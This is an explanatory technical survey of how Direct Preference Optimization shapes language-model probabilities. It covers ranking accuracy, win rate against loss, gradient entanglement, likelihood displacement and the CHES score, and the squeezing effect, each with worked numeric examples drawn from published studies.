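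In the Pythia run that the paper presents in detail, the loss fell steadily while the rankings hardly changed. When validation loss was lowest, before the model began to overfit, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. If half the pairs start out wrong, correcting a tenth of those adds at most five percentage points to ranking accuracy, and some pairs that started out right became wrong, which reduces the gain. Most of the increase in margin was on pairs already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting began.

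The other models and seeds gave similar results, according to the paper. But Llama 2 was trained for only one epoch because of the cost, so its runs provide less evidence about what happens after overfitting. All nine runs also used the same dataset.

The paper also measured ranking accuracy in published models. On the HH-RLHF test set, Tulu 2 7B scored 46.7 per cent before DPO and 46.1 per cent after it, while Zephyr 7B went from 46.2 to 46.5 per cent. All four scores are below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The changes are too small to mean much in a sample of 1,000 pairs, and HH-RLHF may not have been among the data for either DPO run.

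Length probably explains much of this, because preferred responses are usually longer, which tends to give them lower absolute likelihoods. When Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the number of tokens, the same four scores rose to between 49.5 and 51.8 per cent. They warn that the corrected scores may not be meaningful either, because nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised distribution.

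A difference in length can make the reference gap very large, as in one of the pairs that the paper lists as hard to learn. A user asks about VPN services, thanks the assistant for its help and says they will look up reviews. The preferred response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the dispreferred one is "You're welcome." The reference gap is −457.6 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ for the model to rank the preferred response first. The loss at the best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds, was 3.05, up from a starting value of 0.69, so DPO had moved this pair in the wrong direction.

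There seems to be little reason to want this ranking to flip. A stock phrase of a few tokens is bound to be more likely than one exact wording of a long paragraph. This holds even in a model that nearly always gives further advice, because such a model spreads its probability over countless other wordings. To reverse the order, training would have to make the model produce the paragraph almost word for word or almost never produce the phrase.

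The paper's comparison with an ideal model has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues used the formula for $\text{gap}^*$ to estimate the ranking accuracy that perfect training would give on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with four human votes per pair. For Zephyr 7B after DPO, the median estimate over a range of values of $\beta$ was 99 per cent, while the measured accuracy was 42 per cent. The estimate converts a unanimous vote into odds of about 1,000 to 1, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is enough to overturn a reference gap of −69, but four votes are too few to establish such odds. The estimate also assumes training on the test pairs, which may not have been in the published models' training data. The difference between the estimated and measured accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of how far DPO falls short of its own objective, although the low rate of flips in the controlled runs does not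 depend on this estimate.

### Work since 2024

Later papers have mostly built on the finding, and few appear to have directly repeated the flip count on current models. *FocalPO* (2025) accepts that DPO cannot correct wrongly ranked pairs and concentrates training on the pairs the model already ranks correctly. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead tries to fix the pairs that stay wrongly ranked. It generates one more response to each prompt by greedy decoding from the reference model, and penalises the trained model for that response as long as the pair's log-probability gap is negative.

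*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* tracks the average log-probability gap over the pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. This statistic suits the problem well because the average over all pairs can rise while the average over these pairs stays far below zero.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from newer data. The researchers ran DPO on Llama-3-8B with three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by the difference between the two responses' ratings. Training on pairs with small differences led to lower reward accuracy and lower win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Difficulty based on ratings is different from difficulty based on the reference gap, since two responses with close ratings may have any reference gap. Reward accuracy also does not show whether a ranking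 flipped.

A trained model can rank responses wrongly for reasons other than a wrong reference ranking. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and three responses, whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the second response is best. Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely.

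With ten comparisons for each pair of responses, DPO gives the three responses probabilities of 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, so the second response, which is the best, ranks first. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only five for each of the other pairs, the probabilities become 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The best response now ranks last, and the average reward is 0.895, below the 1.0 that equal probabilities would give. The change came from the many comparisons between the first and third responses, not from errors in the labels. Those comparisons pushed $\theta$ up, and with only one parameter the model could not fit them without lowering the probability of the second response. Real language models have billions of parameters but share them across responses, so the relative frequency of different comparisons may matter for them too.

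### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate

The win rate is the probability that a judge prefers a model's response to a competitor's, often the reference model's. Chen and colleagues compared it with ranking accuracy in Pythia 2.8B, using a GPT-4 judge and 500 responses to prompts from the training set. Early in DPO training, the two rose together. Later, as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate declined. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling during this decline, whereas ordinary overfitting would have raised it.

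Chen and colleagues then trained versions of the model with a modified loss that multiplies the reference model's gap by a constant, from 0 (no reference model) to 2 (twice the usual influence). Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when the constant was 1.25 or more. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining, but they did not test this.

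Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, attribute the divergence to the structure of the loss. They start from two requirements for evaluating a model with preference data. A model that always gives one response should score higher the more often raters prefer that response to the competitor's. The score of a model that gives several responses should weight each one by how often the model gives it. Zhang and Ranganath prove that only the win rate, or a version that first applies an increasing function to each preference probability, meets both requirements.

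The DPO loss fails the second requirement because it averages over a fixed dataset. A model can rank two recorded responses correctly and still put most of its probability on a third, much worse one, as in the four-response example where D gained probability. Sampling the pairs from the reference model does not help, since the trained model may give high probability to a response that the reference model almost never produced.

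Using fresh pairs throughout training would remove that problem, but Zhang and Ranganath show that even with them, a lower loss can accompany a lower win rate. In one of their counterexamples, a prompt has three possible responses. Raters prefer the first to the second 90 per cent of the time and the second to the third 60 per cent. Each comparison pairs a response from the trained model with one from the reference model, and $\beta$ is 1.

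| | First response | Second response | Third response | DPO loss | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Model P | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 69% |
| Model Q | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | just over 70% |

Model P has the lower loss but also the lower win rate. Its KL divergence from the reference model is slightly higher, at 0.87 against 0.86, so the KL penalty cannot explain its lower loss.

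The comparison between the second and third responses explains much of the result. The loss treats the margin as an estimate of how strongly raters agree, and for a 60–40 split the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41. Model Q's margin is 3.5, which implies near certainty, while Model P's is −1.8, which favours the wrong response. Q's average loss on this comparison is 1.44, higher than P's 1.22, because Q is so overconfident, even though it favours the right response. The win rate depends only on how often a model gives a response that raters like, and Q does so more often.

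The difference in win rate here is only a point or two. A counterexample like this proves that a lower loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, but it cannot show how often the two fail to improve together in real training runs. The evidence for that comes mainly from measurements such as those on Pythia.

In their experiment, Zhang and Ranganath instead tested whether methods that optimise the win rate directly do better in practice. They finetuned Pythia 2.8B on two public datasets, OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF, and trained a judge model for each one. The judge relabelled all the pairs and later scored the responses to 100 test prompts, so its preferences were correct by definition. They also calculated the win rate that a perfectly trained model would reach with each method.

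SFT and DPO with large values of $\beta$ came close to their expected win rates. DPO with small values fell short, and so did RLHF, which optimises a version of the win rate with a KL penalty. RLHF did no better when given the judge's exact preferences instead of a learned reward. Across the variants that optimise the win rate, how well training lowered the loss predicted the test win rate better than the choice of objective did. The theoretical advantage of these methods over DPO was therefore hard to achieve in practice, at least at this scale. Zhang and Ranganath recommend that developers who use DPO choose checkpoints by a measure other than the loss, such as the win rate.

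### Two fixed texts

The same reasoning counts against ranking accuracy, which compares two texts that the model may never generate. In the earlier example with log-probabilities of −97 and −103, the model ranks the pair correctly, but the chance of sampling the preferred response word for word is less than one in $10^{42}$. The quality of the model's answers to that prompt depends on all the other responses it could give. Chen and colleagues largely accept this. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and they note that a model could learn to classify preference pairs extremely well without writing well.

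They add that poor rankings could do harm when developers use language models to judge responses, including their own. But a judge normally reads both responses and then writes a verdict, as Zhang and Ranganath's judge does by answering A or B. The ability to compare responses this way is separate from the likelihood the model gives to each response as its own answer.

The gap between two texts matters more directly when responses are short. Suppose the two responses in a preference pair are "yes" and "no", and together they have nearly all the probability. If DPO raises the gap from −8 to −3, the preferred word's share of samples at temperature 1 grows from 0.03 to 4.7 per cent. Ranking accuracy does not change, and greedy decoding still gives the dispreferred word every time.

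## Why the preferred response can lose probability

The DPO loss allows the preferred response to lose probability but does not require it. Whether this happens depends on how each training step changes the model's parameters, because a step that makes one response less likely usually changes the probability of the other too.

### One step of training

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, $\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_w)$, and let $g_l$ be the same for the dispreferred response. Each gradient has one entry for every parameter and points in the direction that raises the log-probability fastest. In this notation, with $m$ for the margin, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

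$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l).$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters a small distance against this gradient. With step size $\eta$, the change is

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m).$$

Every step therefore adds the preferred response's gradient and subtracts the dispreferred response's, with equal weight.

A small change in the parameters alters a log-probability by approximately the inner product of its gradient and that change. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, use this to work out what one step does to each response:

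$$\Delta \ell_\theta(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \ell_\theta(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

This effect is called gradient entanglement because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other's gradient. In the first formula, $\|g_w\|^2$ is the gain from pushing the preferred response up, and $g_w \cdot g_l$ is the side effect of pushing the dispreferred one down. If the two gradients point in similar directions, lowering the probability of one response also lowers the other's.

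Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the dispreferred one, and the inner product is 5. In units of $C$, the preferred log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the dispreferred one by 5 − 9 = −4. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 3, so the loss falls too. The table compares this case with two others.

| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in gap |
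|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |

The change in the gap is always $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which cannot be negative. The preferred response loses probability when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. In the first row, the cosine is 0.83 and the ratio is 0.67. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the preferred response's probability can fall only if the dispreferred response has the longer gradient and the two gradients are somewhat similar in direction.

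Yuan and colleagues often found that the dispreferred response had a longer gradient than the preferred one. The softmax function may explain this, because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, which is close to 0 for a nearly certain token and close to 1 for an unlikely one. Lowering a response's probability therefore tends to lengthen its gradient.

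The case in the second row also occurs in practice. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues show one run with Mistral 7B in which both log-probabilities mostly rose, and one with Llama-3 8B in which both fell.

### Tokens that both responses share

Two responses to the same prompt often share many tokens, which can make the responses' gradients similar. Suppose the preferred response is "Positive sentiment" and the dispreferred one is "Negative sentiment". The model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.8 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative". The preferred response pushes the logit of "sentiment" up with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while the dispreferred response pushes it down with a strength of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If both pushes act on the same logit, "sentiment" becomes less likely, even in the preferred response.

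Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for two responses that differ in one token, assuming that each later token is at least as probable in the preferred response as in the dispreferred one. After one training step, the tokens before the difference keep the same probabilities. In the preferred response, the differing token becomes more probable and each later token becomes less probable or stays the same, so a longer shared ending means a larger total drop across those later tokens.

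They tested this by training GPT-2 small to prefer the correct sentiment label for a tweet. Training made the preferred response more likely when the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative." It made the preferred response less likely when both responses ended with "sentiment", and reduced its probability further when both ended with "sentiment based on my judgement". The two responses' gradients had a negative inner product for the contrasting words and a cosine similarity close to 1 for some of the shared words.

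The single-step formula did less well in this experiment. In the runs with shared endings, the measured gradients met its condition for the preferred response's likelihood to rise, but the likelihood fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose. The formula also covers only one pair, whereas a real training step usually combines several. The experiment is therefore better evidence that shared tokens lower the preferred response's likelihood than that the formula can predict each step.

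### How one token can lose to a third

Razin and colleagues found that the preferred response can lose probability even when both responses are single tokens, with no shared ending. Their explanation starts from how the model's last layer produces logits. The network computes a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding, from the text so far. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$, which does not depend on the text. The token's logit is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$.

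Suppose first that training changes only the unembeddings. A DPO step then adds a multiple of $h$ to the preferred token's unembedding and subtracts the same amount from the dispreferred token's. The preferred logit rises, the dispreferred logit falls and all others stay the same. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the probabilities of the two tokens, the preferred log-probability grows at a rate proportional to

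$$(1 - p_w + p_l)\,\|h\|^2,$$

which is never negative. With a frozen hidden embedding, training on one such pair cannot make the preferred token less likely.

In a full network, the hidden embedding changes as well. The gap between the two logits is $(W_w - W_l) \cdot h$, so training moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$. This changes the logit of every token, including those in neither response, and a third token's logit may rise more than the preferred token's.

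The theorem gives the combined effect. Let $\overline{W}$ be the average of all unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; (W_w - \overline{W})\cdot(W_w - W_l) + (1 - p_w + p_l)\,\|h\|^2.$$

Here $t$ is training time, and the formula describes the limit of very small steps. The second term is the one from the frozen case. The first term can be negative because the preferred and dispreferred unembeddings have a large inner product, or because the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the direction $W_w - W_l$.

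A small invented example illustrates the second reason. Suppose there are only three tokens, with "No" preferred, "Never" dispreferred, and "Yes" neither. Their unembeddings are two-dimensional and stay fixed. Training moves $h$ by 0.1 times the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never", a difference of (−2, 1).

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
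| Change in logit | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Probability after | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" grows from 2.6 to 3.1, which lowers the loss. The logit of "No" also rises, but the logit of "Yes" rises four times as much, so "No" loses probability.

Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but similar geometry seems to be common. Razin and colleagues split $W_w - W_l$ into a part parallel to the preferred token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger for every model and token pair they examined. A token can therefore gain from the step without resembling the preferred token. Since unembeddings often encode meaning, subtracting "Never" from "No" may remove much of the negative meaning of "No".

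### Experiments with one prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement needs long responses or large datasets by training models to say, with one token, whether they agreed with a statement from the Persona dataset. They first trained the models for one epoch with SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

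| Model | Preferred token | Dispreferred token | Probability of preferred token | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.59 |

As in the invented example, training OLMo-1B and Gemma-2B to prefer "No" over "Never" made forms of "yes" more probable. According to Razin and colleagues, such reversals often happened when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings.

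SFT had left several preferred tokens with probabilities of 0.96 or more, so they had little room to rise. Part of the result could therefore reflect these high starting probabilities. However, Razin and colleagues report similar findings for base models without SFT, and for IPO, a DPO variant that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

Developers do not normally train on one prompt at a time, so the size of these falls is a poor guide to ordinary training runs. The preferred token often remained more probable than the dispreferred one, so displacement is a separate problem from ranking the two incorrectly.

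### Longer responses and the CHES score

In a longer response, the model computes a new hidden embedding before each token. To extend the theory to this case, Razin and colleagues use the unconstrained features model, which treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter that training can change directly. This makes the mathematics manageable, but in a real model all the hidden embeddings come from the same network weights, so training cannot change one without affecting others. The theory also describes only the change at a given moment in training, not where a whole run will end.

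With free hidden embeddings, the rate of change gains terms that depend on inner products between them. Some of these products compare positions in the preferred response with positions in the dispreferred one, and others compare positions within the preferred response. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token predictions. On average, more than 69 per cent of these coefficients were positive across the three models and two preference datasets. Setting all of them to 1 gives the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

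$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}, \quad H_l = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}.$$

The score is the inner product of $H_w$ and $H_l$ minus the squared length of $H_w$. Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the dispreferred response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. For example, if $H_w$ is (3, 1), the score is 17 − 10 = 7 when $H_l$ is (5, 2) and 5 − 10 = −5 when $H_l$ is (1, 2).

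The CHES score has the same form as the expression for gradient entanglement with the sign reversed, $g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_w\|^2$. The forms match because the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the unembeddings is a sum over hidden embeddings, each multiplied by a prediction error. CHES leaves out the prediction errors. Computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset and no gradients.

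### A test on subsets of real data

Razin and colleagues then checked whether the score identifies the pairs that cause displacement in ordinary preference data. They computed it for every pair in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm and took subsets of 512 pairs with scores around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a separate model on each subset with DPO and measured the change in the average log-probability of the subset's preferred responses.

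On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by severity of displacement, for every model. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell sharply after training on high-scoring subsets and rose after training on low-scoring ones. Experiments on AlpacaFarm and with IPO gave similar results.

Two other similarity measures failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. With subsets chosen by either measure, the preferred responses gained likelihood at almost every percentile, and the few decreases were small.

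It is less clear that CHES succeeded because it measures similarity in content. In current models, the hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have positive inner products (over 99 per cent of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback). The score therefore depends heavily on length. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, the score would be

$$|y_w|\,\big(|y_l| - |y_w|\big).$$

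A preferred response of 100 tokens and a dispreferred one of 150 would then score 5,000, and swapping the two would give −7,500. Razin and colleagues observed that the dispreferred response was often longer in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. The percentile test supports CHES as a predictor, but it does not separate the effect of similar content from that of length.

A length-normalised version of the score divides each sum by the number of tokens in its response. Razin and colleagues used it on pairs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had generated in response to unsafe requests. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, which fits the idea that similar responses cause displacement. Razin and colleagues later used the normalised score to filter training data.

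### Other explanations

Razin and colleagues review several other causes proposed in earlier papers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) pointed to limited model capacity and to having many training examples. A model with too few parameters might be unable to raise the probability of all the preferred responses at once. The single-prompt experiments suggest that limited capacity is not necessary for a preferred response to lose probability, since an 8-billion-parameter model surely has the capacity to make one token likely after one prompt.

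Training on many examples can make the preferred response lose even more probability. Suppose "Yes" is the preferred response to one prompt, and "Sure" is preferred over "Never" for another. Training on the second pair also tends to raise the probability of "Sure" after the first prompt, because the hidden embeddings of different prompts usually have positive inner products. If "Sure" is already more likely than "Never" after the first prompt, "Yes" loses probability there, even though the two pairs do not contradict each other.

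Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) attributed displacement to pairs of nearly identical texts. The experiments with GPT-2 support this for responses with a shared ending, but the single-token experiments show that displacement can also occur without one. In the percentile test, edit distance did not predict which pairs caused displacement. These findings are compatible if near-identical wording is only one way for gradients to become similar. For example, two differently worded refusals may have a large edit distance and still produce similar hidden embeddings.

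Rafailov and colleagues attributed the fall to SFT before DPO. The KL identity supports this explanation when the reference model closely matches the distribution of the preferred responses. Displacement also occurs in base models, so it does not require SFT. It is unclear how much SFT contributes in an ordinary run, although Rafailov and colleagues' comparison on Pythia suggests that it can matter.

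The source and quality of the sampled responses might also affect displacement. Off-policy responses can start with low likelihoods, but on-policy sampling does not prevent displacement by itself. When Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests using pairs sampled from the models themselves, the preferred responses lost likelihood and refusal rates fell. With responses from a range of other models and labels from human raters, the preferred responses gained likelihood. The experiment does not show that off-policy data is better, since the two datasets may also have differed in how strongly the responses in each pair contrasted.

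Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves probability mainly to the output that is already most likely. They studied single-token responses with a frozen hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues object that in this setting the upward push on the preferred token always outweighs the squeezing effect, so the preferred token cannot lose probability.

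Their proof covers training on a single pair. With several pairs, updates for one prompt change the unembeddings the model uses for all the others, so a preferred token could lose probability even if all hidden embeddings were frozen. The proof therefore does not rule out squeezing as a contributing cause in ordinary training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists squeezing as one of several patterns, separate from a general drift in which both responses become less likely.

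### Work from 2026 on the balance of the two gradients

Recent work has mostly refined the gradient account. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to noisy pairs, meaning pairs whose preference signal is weak or ambiguous according to model-based similarity measures. The label on such a pair can still be correct. For example, a rater may have good reason to prefer "No" to "Never", even though the model represents the two words similarly.

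Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, ask how the balance between the two gradients affects the outcome. Many preference losses produce a training step of the form $d_w\,g_w - d_l\,g_l$, where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are positive weights that depend on the loss. Yuan and colleagues had already derived the resulting changes for losses based on a margin. The 2026 paper extends the analysis to losses that score each response separately. When the cosine $\rho$ between the gradients is positive, the preferred response keeps or gains likelihood and the dispreferred one does not gain if

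$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}.$$

The paper calls this range the disentanglement band. Below it both responses lose likelihood, and above it both gain.

In the example with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO gives the two gradients equal weight, so its ratio is always 1 and falls below the band. With a ratio of 1.5, the preferred response would change by 1.5 × 4 − 5 = 1 and the dispreferred one by 1.5 × 5 − 9 = −1.5. As the cosine approaches 1, the band narrows to a single point, so when the gradients point in nearly the same direction, almost no ratio makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely.

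The weight that DPO gives to a pair shrinks as the margin grows, but it shrinks equally for both responses. A loss with a separate term for each response can change their relative weight during training. One such loss, DIL-BCE, sets the preferred weight $d_w$ to $\sigma(-u_w)$ and the dispreferred weight $d_l$ to $\sigma(u_l)$, where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the changes in the two log-probabilities relative to the reference model. It therefore pushes the preferred response up harder as that response loses probability. Both weights start at 0.5. If the preferred log-probability then falls by 1 and the dispreferred one by 2, the weights become 0.73 and 0.12, so the ratio $d_w/d_l$ rises from 1 to about 6.

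Chen, Wu and colleagues measured the gradients while training models from the Pythia, Mistral and Qwen families, and found that the cosine was typically positive. On Pythia 2.8B, DPO often lowered the likelihood of both responses, while CPO, a loss that drops the reference model and adds an SFT term, sometimes raised both. These outcomes broadly matched where the weight ratio lay relative to the band. When they rescaled the weights to move the ratio towards the middle of the band, the preferred responses kept their likelihood more often, which is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the match alone.

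Their results also show that a shared margin is not the only source of the problem. DDRO, a loss with a separate term for each response, left the band on Pythia 2.8B and failed to lower the probability of the dispreferred response while preserving that of the preferred one. Separate terms allow the two weights to differ, but both gradients still act on the same parameters.

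## Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities add up to one, so any probability a preferred response loses must go to other responses, but the training pairs do not show which ones. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) tracked many kinds of response during DPO, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected responses and answers to unrelated prompts. Nearly all of them ended up less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the squeezing effect, which moves probability to the outputs that were already most likely.

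### One downward push on one token

The effect comes from the softmax function, so a single prediction with four tokens is enough to show it. Let the probabilities be 0.80, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.01, and treat the four logits as free parameters. Training takes one step of size 1 to lower the log-probability of the last token. The derivative of $\log p_4$ is $1 - p_4$ with respect to that token's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other logit $z_i$. A step in the opposite direction gives

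$$\Delta z_4 = -(1 - p_4), \qquad \Delta z_i = p_i \quad (i \neq 4).$$

Each of the other logits therefore rises by that token's own probability.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Change in logit | +0.80 | +0.12 | +0.07 | −0.99 |
| Probability × $e^{\text{change}}$ | 1.780 | 0.135 | 0.075 | 0.004 |
| Probability after | 0.893 | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

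The third row adds up to 1.995, and dividing by this total gives the last row. Tokens 2 and 3 lose nearly half their probability, although their logits went up. Token 4 could lose at most 0.01, so more than 90 per cent of token 1's gain comes from tokens 2 and 3.

After a second identical step, the first three probabilities are 0.951, 0.032 and 0.017. The push does not weaken as token 4 becomes rarer, because its strength, $1 - p_4$, approaches 1. In DPO, only the growing margin weakens it. Real training takes many steps, each much smaller than this one.

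For small steps, a simple rule shows which tokens gain. The relative change in a token's probability is the change in its logit minus the average change over all tokens, weighted by probability. If training pushes down a token with probability $p_l$, another token $i$ gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_l.$$

The next table applies the rule to three cases and gives the exact result of a step of size 1.

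| Probabilities before | Token that training pushes down | Threshold for a gain | Probabilities after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.12, 0.07, 0.01 | Token 4 | 0.65 | 0.893, 0.068, 0.038, 0.002 |
| 0.80, 0.12, 0.07, 0.01 | Token 1 | below 0 | 0.748, 0.155, 0.086, 0.012 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Token 4 | 0 | 0.297, 0.297, 0.297, 0.109 |

When training pushes down an token's probability, tokens other than the most likely one can lose probability too, but only if the distribution is sharply peaked and the token being pushed down is already unlikely. If training pushes down the most likely token instead, all the others gain probability.

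### Guarantees and trends

Ren and Sutherland prove that a training step that pushes down one token always lowers that token's probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other token. This happens because the pushed-down token's logit is the only one that falls, and the most likely other token's logit rises the most. The proofs cover a single step of logistic regression with fixed input features, in which only the last layer learns.

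The rest of their account describes what they call trends. Likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the target is less likely. They support these trends with approximate arguments and a simulation with 50 classes. When the simulation pushed down a class with a probability of about $10^{-5}$, the most likely class gained probability and all the others lost it, including three that had been fairly likely. Those three gained when the simulation pushed down the most likely class instead.

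This is why off-policy pairs should make squeezing worse. A dispreferred response from another model often contains tokens to which the model in training assigns low probability, whereas one sampled from the model itself tends to consist of likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland's evidence for this contrast comes from their theory and simulation, since their language-model experiments cover only off-policy DPO. They left on-policy training for later because its responses keep changing, which makes it hard to track with a fixed set of texts.

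### The upward push on the preferred response

Raising the preferred token's logit can cancel the squeezing. As with the frozen hidden embedding, a DPO step on two tokens that follow the same text changes only the logits of those tokens. If token 2 is preferred to token 4 in the example above, a step of size 1 raises the probability of the preferred token and lowers that of the most likely token, giving probabilities of 0.667, 0.272, 0.058 and 0.003.

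Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing dominates when the two contexts are dissimilar. Once two responses diverge, each later token follows different text, so no upward push on the same prediction offsets the downward push on a dispreferred token. The downward push then affects predictions in other contexts through shared parameters.

No one has proved how these pushes combine in a full network, and Ren and Sutherland leave a detailed analysis to future work. The case for squeezing in language models therefore depends on measurements.

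### What happened to the tracked responses

Ren and Sutherland trained four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion) on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the two original responses, ChatGPT's paraphrases of both, preferred responses to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words.

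The probability of the preferred response fell most slowly, followed by its paraphrases, which received no direct upward push. Paraphrases of the dispreferred response fell faster, and the dispreferred response itself fell fastest. This order fits the idea that each push also affects similar texts.

To find the missing probability, researchers scored what they call the greedy response. At each position in the preferred response, they gave the model the prompt and the preferred text up to that point, took the most probable next token and recorded its log-probability. The sum of these log-probabilities rose by 50, from −113 to −63, within eight epochs of DPO. The log-probability of the preferred response had risen by only 40, from −130 to −90, during SFT.

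The name is slightly misleading, because the model never generates this sequence. Each token is the most probable one after the preferred text up to that point, not after the tokens chosen before it, and the most probable token at a position can change during training. The score measures how sharply peaked the model's predictions are along the preferred response. It uses the same contexts as the preferred response's own log-probability. Since the score rose while that log-probability fell, the model must have become more confident in tokens other than the preferred ones at some positions.

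Longer SFT before DPO made the probabilities of the tracked responses fall faster. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to a more peaked starting distribution, in which the dispreferred responses were less likely. The KL identity could also explain the faster fall for the preferred responses.

The other comparison is more specific to squeezing. Ren and Sutherland included the dispreferred responses in SFT, so that DPO would start by lowering the probability of text that was already likely. The greedy score then dropped at the start of DPO and later rose more slowly than in the standard run, and the other responses also lost probability more slowly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* repeated this change on Pythia-410M. Unrelated responses lost 20.3 log units instead of 27.6, but preferred responses lost 12.2 instead of 11.9. Squeezing may therefore explain the drop for unrelated responses better than the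 drop for preferred ones.

### A measurement from 2026

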